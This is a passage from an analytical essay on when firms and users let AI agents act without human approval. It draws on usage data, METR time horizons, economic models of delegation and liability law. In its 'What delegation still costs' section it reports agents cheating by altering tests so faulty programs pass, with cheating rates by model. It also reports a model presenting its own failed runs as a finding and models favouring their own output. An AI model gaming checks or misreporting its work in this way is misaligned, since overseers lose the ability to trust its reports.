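On the Claude.ai website, automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, but Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation was ahead again by November, with 52% of conversations to automation's 45%. The trade publication PPC Land gives augmentation's share in February 2026 as 53%. Anthropic had released a better model, Opus 4.5, in the meantime, but people did not immediately hand over more of their chats. This gives some support to the fifth premise, though people with whole tasks to delegate may have moved to Claude Code.

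Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API delegated much more. The index's September 2025 edition classed 77% of this use as automation. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly in API traffic too, while PPC Land says automation there fell sharply, which it attributes to a change in how workflows were classified. If automation fell sharply while augmentation rose only slightly, much of the traffic must now be classed as neither. That looks more like a measurement problem than a decision by thousands of businesses to automate less.

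The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), changes the method again. It adds labels for what each conversation produced and counts chats together with conversations in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. This gives a fuller picture of what Claude produces but combines assistant use with agent use.

None of these shares measures delegation exactly. A lawyer who asks for a complete contract and reads it before sending it has "automated" the drafting but still approves the result. A company could also collaborate closely with an agent on a plan and then let the agent carry it out unsupervised.

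Surveys by outsiders suggest that most firms were still cautious about agents in 2025. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey of nearly 2,000 people at organisations around the world by the consultancy McKinsey, 23% said their organisation was expanding the use of an agent somewhere and another 39% said it was experimenting. In any single business function, such as marketing or IT, no more than 10% were expanding one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), which surveyed people who build agents, found that about two-thirds of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Both surveys predate most of the growth in revenue, so they describe the start of the boom better than its present state.

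### What sellers and investors did

Some of the apparent demand for agents comes from the way companies sell them. When OpenAI added Dots to its $20 subscription, millions of people who had paid for a chatbot gained an agent without deciding to buy one. Bundling also inflates the figures for tools. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household Office subscriptions and raised the price, by $3 a month in the United States. Australia's competition regulator sued that October, alleging that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. These households' subscriptions therefore show very little about whether they wanted AI.

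Low prices can also exaggerate demand. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude Code and said that one customer on a $200-a-month plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Investors have pushed the companies toward growth on a far larger scale than General Magic's shareholders did. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. The total equals 11 years of revenue at October's rate. In its filing, the company also warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). A company with so much computing to pay for needs customers who use a lot of it, and agents use a lot. It would therefore have promoted agents even if customers had been equally happy with advice. Sellers now advertise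 delegation directly. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI promises that the model can "take on many time-consuming life tasks for you, faster than you can."

Other suppliers relabelled existing products as agents with few other changes, a practice the research firm Gartner called "agent washing" in June 2025. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. It also predicted that organisations would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Gartner sells advice to companies worried about such problems, but its forecast fits a period in which many firms bought agents because their competitors had.

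A few firms delegated work to AI and then brought some people back. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant for most enquiries. In Australia, Commonwealth Bank cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August 2025 when its call centres were still busy. Both companies had removed people before they knew how well the software would do the whole job, but neither went back to having a person approve each of its answers.

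Supply appears to have come first. Companies built agents, advertised them and gave them away before they had much evidence that anyone would pay. Since 2025, coding agents have brought in too much money for bundling and investors' hopes to explain their growth. There is not yet similar evidence for personal agents.

### Whether users switch off approval

A supplier can see in its own data how customers configure what they buy, which revenue doesn't show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of such data. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) made through the API by thousands of customers' products, but could not connect these calls into sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading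 it.

The first measure was the length of a turn, the time from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of work changed because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined tasks.

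The rise in turn length was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed to the rise. Turn length measures these only roughly, because a better model may finish the same work sooner.

The evidence about approval is more direct. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user switches this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Because approval is required by default, these users had to choose to delegate. This is close to the ideal test of the first premise, and the result matches what operators did at Google's data centres and what Karnofsky expected.

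Some of the increase may have occurred because the people who kept using the product were readier to delegate from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Even among these heavy users, more than half of sessions included some manual approval.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A new user who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise Claude, though it acknowledges that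 experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more help.

Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) and less often to ask for approval or confirmation (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some of what looks like demand for human control is therefore behavior that Anthropic trained into the model.

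At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Results improved as supervision decreased, contrary to the fifth premise. However, Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well and have a stake in its success.

The API data cover a wider range of work, although software still accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. This share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of this size.

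The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the data, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. Customers may still review the results later, outside the data. "Involvement" can also mean much less than approval. The sample gives more weight to long chains of actions, such as repeated edits to a file, than to agents that finish quickly, and some of the calls may come from tests.

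Customers mostly gave agents freedom where mistakes would matter little. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude rated routine checks of computer systems 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. It rated retrieving patients' medical records 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The main exceptions, such as planting hidden code to steal passwords, were probably security tests. Cryptocurrency trading was rated 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems too low, though the researchers could not tell whether any of the trades were real.

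Anthropic earns more when customers let its agents run, and it uses the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. The study's figures on automatic approval are still more informative than a survey would be, because they record what users did.

### Newer data and other suppliers

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* contains Claude Code data up to April 2026 from companies that use Jellyfish's software to track engineering work. The median session lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about double Anthropic's figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Jellyfish studied business customers and counted idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

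Jellyfish's data also cast some doubt on the smooth rise that Anthropic found. The longest turns stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with the previous model, jumped above 150 when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90. Users seem to have tried longer turns to test the new model and then returned to shorter ones, so a model release can matter more than Anthropic's study implied.

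Two of Jellyfish Research's conclusions are weaker. It found low supervision in 83% of the longest turns and only 9% of the shorter ones. But it measured supervision as the human's share of the time and ended each turn when the human next did something, so long turns almost had to show low supervision. It also called long-running agents more productive because they saved about 20 times as many code changes per turn as short-running ones. However, the longest turns lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they produced fewer changes per minute. The slower rate may not matter to a programmer who does other work while the agent runs.

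For other suppliers, the published evidence mostly covers which tasks agents do or how well they do them. A study by Yang and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that people used the search company Perplexity's agent mainly for productivity and learning. OpenAI and Google have released data on how well their models handle their own employees' work, but not on how often customers switch off approval. Claude Code's users may be typical of programmers, but nobody has shown that they represent agent users in general.

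### METR's time horizon

People often compare these running times with the time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do, from the non-profit research group METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks an agent can complete. An agent should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

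Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then has each model try every task about eight times. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. One can write the curve as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

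The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about one working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out about ten months later, and going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, so the two estimates fit the faster rate well.

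The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the group had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of the November update, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

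METR's time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, so a horizon of a week doesn't mean that an agent runs for a week. Jellyfish made this mistake when it inferred from METR's trend that agents would soon be able to run for four hours on a single task. An agent may finish in 20 minutes what takes a person a day, or spend three hours waiting for a test. METR also tests agents without human help or real consequences, whereas users of Claude Code interrupt it and it stops to ask questions. Anthropic compares its 42-minute figure for the longest turns with the five-hour horizon of Opus 4.5, but warns that the two measure different things. Anthropic may be right that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, but the gap between those two numbers doesn't prove it.

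The 50% success rate matters even more to a buyer. If the horizon is 40 hours and *b* is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A company that can check the result cheaply may want an agent that succeeds half the time on a week's work, but one that can't check it would be sensible to delegate only the 24-minute tasks.

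The horizon is also shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal data with estimates that extend METR's measure using another index of AI ability. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its employees' tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. For OpenAI, an estimated ten hours would become about 18 minutes.

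Reinforcement learning explains part of the difference, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at tasks that need judgement too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

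### What delegation still costs

An agent that works alone may take shortcuts, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes data on how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Supplier | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
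| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences would change a buyer's decision. In the earlier example, a review cost $2 and caught 80% of errors. If cheating were the only error, reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra's work would save money only if an instance of cheating cost more than about $310. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the threshold would be $4, so almost any business would keep the reviewer. Agents probably cheat less in ordinary work, which may seldom offer the opportunities to cheat that these scenarios do. But cheating is harder to notice than an honest mistake, because the result looks like success.

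A supplier's newest model isn't always safer in this respect. Earlier in 2026, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table. A company that removed its reviewers because of one model's record would therefore need to check again after each upgrade.

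An agent's honest work may still be too poor to use. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. That is rapid improvement, but a client who delegated all of these projects to Fable 5 would have received unacceptable work about five times out of six.

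The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group graded models in October on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every task would still have needed correction or a fresh start. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Someone who read only the conclusion might miss that mistake, which a person who understood the experiment could catch.

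Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company can't yet rely on a model to approve its own work.

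But Epoch had already taken one task out of the October test. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to other tasks as models reach the standard. Epoch's staff still wanted good charts and valued their own judgement no less, but they began handing over the work once most of the model's charts no longer needed correcting. Improvement was enough to overturn the fifth premise for this task, though a person still has to check the result for the rest of Epoch's work.

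## What decides whether a firm lets AI act alone

Comparing the cost of a review with the losses a reviewer would prevent explains why Epoch handed only its basic charts over to AI. But this comparison leaves out the cost of delay, the law, and the possibility that an error harms someone other than the firm.

### A condition for dropping approval

The following condition adds these factors. It is an illustration with invented figures, not an established result. A firm gains by dropping approval when

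*c* + *d* > (*e*ₐ − *e*ᵣ) × *s* × *L* + *k*.

The left side is what the firm saves on each decision, where *c* is the cost of the review and *d* is the cost of the delay. The right side is what it expects to lose. The AI makes errors at the rate *e*ₐ when it acts alone, and *e*ᵣ is the rate when a person reviews its work. *L* is the total loss from an error, *s* is the share of that loss the firm bears, and *k* is any legal cost of acting without review. (Apart from *L*, the letters have new meanings here.)

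| | Card payment | High-stakes decision | High-stakes decision, loss mostly on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and delay, *c* + *d* | $1 + $0.20 | $50 + $0 | $50 + $0 |
| Error gap, *e*ₐ − *e*ᵣ | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Loss per error, *L* | $100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Firm's share, *s* | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Firm's expected loss without review | $0.50 | $2,000 | $40 |
| Result | The AI acts | A person reviews | The AI acts |

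Reviewing the card payment would cost $1.20 and prevent only 50 cents of losses, so the firm lets the AI act alone. In the high-stakes case, a $50 review prevents $2,000 of losses, so the firm keeps it. The error gap would have to fall fortyfold, from 2% to 0.05%, for the firm to break even by dropping the review.

In the last column, the firm saves $10 by dropping a review that would have left society as a whole $1,950 better off. A fall in *s* can therefore produce the same change in behaviour as a large improvement in the AI. A firm may escape most of a loss because the victims cannot trace the loss to the AI, or because the firm would go bankrupt before paying in full.

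The condition uses averages, which suits a card issuer with millions of similar decisions. But a firm has reason to pay for more review than the average loss would justify if one error could ruin it, or if the same fault could affect thousands of decisions before anyone noticed.

### Reviewers who make mistakes or check only some cases

Reviewers can also add errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the AI's errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces the error rate to about 2%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, review raises it to about 1.2%, and the firm would do better without the reviewer even if the review were free. Chess players similarly found that they did worse when they overruled their programs.

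This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they often aren't. A lender loses much less by refusing a good customer than by lending to someone who never repays, so it may sensibly keep a reviewer who makes more mistakes overall but prevents the expensive ones.

A firm can also review only a sample of decisions. Reviewing a random tenth of payments costs about a tenth as much as reviewing them all and catches about a tenth of the errors, so if full review isn't worth its cost for the errors it catches, random review isn't either. But a random sample also lets the firm estimate the AI's error rate. In a sample of 1,000 payments, it would expect about five errors at a rate of 0.5% and about 50 at a rate of 5%, so it would soon notice if an upgrade had made the AI much worse.

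Reviewing only the doubtful cases works better. Suppose software can flag a tenth of card payments that contains 80% of the avoidable errors. The error gap in that tenth is 4%, so each review prevents $4 of losses and costs $1.20. Among the other payments, a review prevents only about 11 cents of losses. The firm should send the flagged payments to a person and let the software decide the rest, which is roughly how American Express and AT&T Capital divided their decisions.

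### Formal and real authority

An approval step shows who has the right to decide, but the person with that right may not be making the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority." The paper's model is about people, but it applies fairly directly to a manager who approves an AI's proposals.

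In the model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worthwhile. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she chooses the project she prefers. If she fails, she accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

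Suppose an AI makes a proposal for every decision, and a manager has time to investigate one in ten. The AI then has real authority over the other 90% of decisions, although the manager signs every proposal. Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or decisions are urgent. A person supervising several fast agents is likely to face both problems.

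When a reviewer rubber-stamps an AI's work, the firm pays *c* for a review that hardly lowers the error rate. In the model, it is rational for the superior to approve the subordinate's favourite project only because that project is worth at least something to her. This assumption fails when an AI alters a test to hide a faulty program, because its proposal can be worse than doing nothing.

Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation," in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision later at some cost. She reverses it only when the mistake would cost more than the reversal. In the high-stakes case above, suppose the firm can detect any error promptly and undo it for $1,000. *L* falls from $100,000 to $1,000, and the expected loss falls from $2,000 to $20. The $50 review is no longer worthwhile, even though the AI is no more reliable.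 A company that sells agents can therefore make customers more willing to delegate by making errors easier to undo, as well as by making the model more reliable.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a firm that has both an AI and a human employee. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The employee has to work to find an option and may prefer a different one than the firm does. The firm chooses which of them has the final say, knowing the employee will put in less effort if the AI is likely to find an answer anyway.

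With the simplest effort costs in the paper, the employee finds an option with probability 1 − *E* if the AI has the final say, and 1 − β*E* if the employee has it. Here β is the value of the AI's choice to the employee, as a fraction of the value of the employee's own favourite. Suppose β is 0.5, the best option is worth $100 to the firm, and the employee's favourite is worth $90 to the firm. The formulas then give these average results for the firm:

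| How often the AI finds the best option | AI has the final say | Employee has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| 50% of the time | $72.50 | $80.00 |
| 95% of the time | $95.20 | $92.40 |

Athey and colleagues conclude that a mediocre AI leaves the firm worse off than no AI, because the employee's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. If the firm has to use this AI, it should leave the employee in charge. Once the AI is right 95% of the time, the firm should give it the final say. More surprisingly, the paper also concludes that a firm may gain by making its AI less reliable than it could be, because this keeps staff alert.

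The example favours the employee by assuming they never fail when working alone, and the paper is purely theoretical. But it shows why the delegation condition is hard to apply. The value of *e*ᵣ depends on how hard the reviewer works, and a better AI makes fewer errors but may also make its reviewer less careful. A firm that measured its reviewers' performance before upgrading its AI may therefore overestimate what they contribute afterwards.

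*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Delegating can still be reasonable. In the card-payment example, a reviewer would improve the results but would cost more than twice what the improvement is worth.

### Who gains from autonomous AI

A firm's choice also affects people with no say in it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which people solve problems of varying difficulty. People with less knowledge become workers, who attempt the problems first, and those with more become solvers, who help when the workers get stuck. Helping takes time, so solvers' time is scarce.

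Ide and Talamàs compare two ways of adding AI to this economy. An autonomous AI can attempt problems itself as well as give help. A non-autonomous AI, which corresponds to Tool AI, can only help a human worker. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because once everyone who wants a tool's help has it, the remaining computers go unused, while autonomous AI could use them to attempt more problems.

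The least knowledgeable workers do best with non-autonomous AI, which helps them solve hard problems without competing for their work, while the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, which takes over routine work and leaves them to handle the exceptions. Ide and Talamàs think this may explain why studies of AI assistants find the largest benefits among weaker workers, and yet employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs after ChatGPT appeared.

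The model's result on output supports Gwern's expectation that agents will outperform tools, but it leaves out the main reason to keep an approval step. In the model, someone who fails to solve a problem just produces nothing. No failure costs $100,000 or harms an outsider, so *L* is very small, and the model applies better to drafting documents than to prescribing drugs.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives a much larger estimate of what autonomy is worth. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World," AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World," AI can do their jobs by itself, and firms can create more agents by buying more computing power. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, varying uncertain quantities such as how many agents a given amount of computing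 power can support.

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth, mean of simulations | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Average annual growth, median of simulations | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean size of economy in 2045 (Tool World = 1) | 1 | 3.55 |

Sytsma describes the gap in 2045 as "three times" in some places and "nearly four times" in others, but the average in the results table is 3.55. A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average a lot. An economy that grew 4.6% a year instead of 2.0% for 20 years would be only about 1.7 times as large, which is closer to the typical simulation.

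Sytsma acknowledges that the assumptions favour Agent World. Its agents are safe and can fully substitute for human workers, and each does the work of one to ten people. The economy adjusts without mass unemployment or political resistance, and agents may start to multiply faster between 2026 and 2030. Tool World, by definition, can't grow beyond what its human population allows, but it still grew faster in about 2% of simulations, where agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

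Sytsma calls Tool World and Agent World extremes rather than forecasts, and the present economy matches neither. Software that approves card charges by itself does not fit Tool World, and a coding agent that needs its work checked falls well short of the workers in Agent World. The simulations also suggest that partial adoption brings only a small part of the gain, with growth rising sharply only when agents make up at least 90% of researchers.

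Sytsma concludes that there are "substantial economic incentives" to develop autonomous AI. That may be true for a government that wants growth, but a gain to the whole economy isn't an incentive for any particular buyer. Much of the growth in Agent World comes from new ideas that raise productivity everywhere, and the firm whose agents produce an idea receives only part of its value. Suppose a company stopped reviewing its research agents' work. Errors would cost it $3 million more than it saved in wages, extra discoveries would earn it $2 million, and other firms would gain $100 million. The economy would gain $99 million, but the company would lose $1 million, so it should keep its reviewers.

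The estimate isn't enough to decide even what a government should want. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice through 2045 if its safety and other benefits were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. That is a modest amount to give up to avoid even a small chance of a permanent catastrophe.

### Competition and managers

The delegation condition leaves out competition. In the card-payment example, dropping review saves 70 cents per payment after subtracting the cost of errors. If competing issuers pass this saving on to shops, an issuer that normally earns 50 cents per payment can't match their prices and keep its reviewers without losing money. It may then have to delegate even if it would rather not, and it may do so before it has measured its AI's error rate.

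Competition encourages firms to keep human review when customers can see errors and hold the firm responsible for them. Klarna began recruiting again after its service suffered, and Availity advertises that its product leaves decisions to people. When customers can't judge quality, as with a medical insurer's reasons for refusing a claim, firms may compete mainly on price.

Managers don't always choose what is best for the firm. Aghion and Tirole treat authority as something employees value, so a firm can sometimes offer it in place of higher pay. A manager who enjoys approving decisions, or who runs a department of reviewers, has a reason to exaggerate how many errors human review catches. A manager has a reason to understate that number if they get credit for cutting wage costs and expect to change jobs before the errors come to light.

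How strongly people want to keep control is unclear. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute the older view that people hesitate by default to let machines decide. Its three experiments involved 841 people making financial and romantic choices for themselves, and managers may behave differently. If Ide and Talamàs are right about who gains from agents, experts have more reason than junior staff to welcome them, so opposition may be weakest among the people with the most influence over what a firm buys.

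### Liability and human oversight

Liability law affects *s*, the share of the loss that falls on the firm. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused Moffatt's claim because its policy did not allow this. It then argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

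The ruling made the airline bear this customer's loss, but it wouldn't necessarily lead a firm to review its chatbot's answers. If one answer in 10,000 led to a payment of C$812, the expected cost would be about eight cents an answer, far less than paying someone to read each one. The airline would do better to correct the chatbot's information. Liability is much more likely to make a firm bring back human review for cases like the $100,000 decision, where it would otherwise pass 98% of the loss to others.

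Laws that require human oversight add a legal cost, *k*. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by law, or has the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A lender that qualifies for either exception can therefore automate its ordinary decisions and pay for human review only when a customer objects.

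In 2023 the EU's highest court applied Article 22 to the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores and left lenders to make the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the rule still applied when lenders had formal authority but SCHUFA had most of the real authority.

The EU AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act also warns of "automation bias," or relying too much on a machine's output. In most cases these rules resemble contingent delegation, because they require effective oversight but not approval of every decision. The rules are stricter for remote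 biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a list of suspects, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

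A small legal cost can change a firm's decision. When the firm bears 2% of the loss, it saves only $10 by dropping review, so a penalty averaging more than $10 per unreviewed decision would make it keep the reviewer. If regulators caught one violation in 1,000, each fine would have to exceed $10,000. But the firm could instead pay someone $1 to sign each decision without reading it, so regulators also have to check whether the review works, as well as whether it takes place.

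### Websites that block agents

An agent that acts on other companies' websites also needs access to them. A dispute over such access between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

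Amazon told Perplexity to stop and later took it to court. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising and upselling. An agent may go straight to the product, skipping the advertisements that a person browsing Amazon would see. The shops that blocked BargainFinder in the 1990s had a similar motive.

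On 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. On 4 August it overturned the order, ruling that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law or its Californian equivalent. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The court meant only that software can't be a legal person, so an assistant that completes a purchase is still Agent AI. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

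The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the court confined it to the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking law and the facts of this case. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. A customer whose agent broke those terms might risk a legal claim or a closed account.

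A shopping agent that retailers block can't help its user, however accurate it is. Weak sales may therefore be a poor measure of demand, as with BargainFinder. Better models won't stop the blocking, because a retailer that earns money from advertising has even more to lose from an agent that shops well.

### How the historical cases fit

The table below applies the condition to the main historical cases. For cars, "approval" means supervision by a driver. Few firms recorded the quantities involved, so most entries are rough judgements, and it is easy to choose values that match a known outcome. The good fits therefore support the condition only modestly. The poor fits are more informative because they show where a firm miscalculated or where something other than the value of approval decided the outcome.

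| Case | Saving from dropping approval | Expected loss from dropping it | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 at Digital, 1980 | Moderate: a supervisor's time | High: R1 was at fault on about 24% of orders | A person checked each diagram | Good |
| American Express card charges | High: a large volume of decisions | Low for clear cases, higher for doubtful ones | Software decided some cases and people kept the rest | Good |
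| Advice on dismissing employees | Low: dismissals were rare | High: tribunal awards | Managers kept the decision | Good |
| MYCIN | Low: a doctor was already treating the patient | Very high: a patient's life | Hospitals did not use even its advice | Poor: the condition doesn't cover whether advice is worth having |
| YouTube's recommendations | Enormous: billions of choices | Tiny for each video | Nobody approved individual choices | Good, but the combined effect of many choices is hard to include in *L* |
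| Market making | Enormous: slow firms lose money | Small for each trade | Software traded without approval | Good |
| Knight Capital's software release | Low: a few minutes' checking | Enormous: more than $460 million | No second technician checked the servers | Poor: the firm skipped a check worth far more than it cost |
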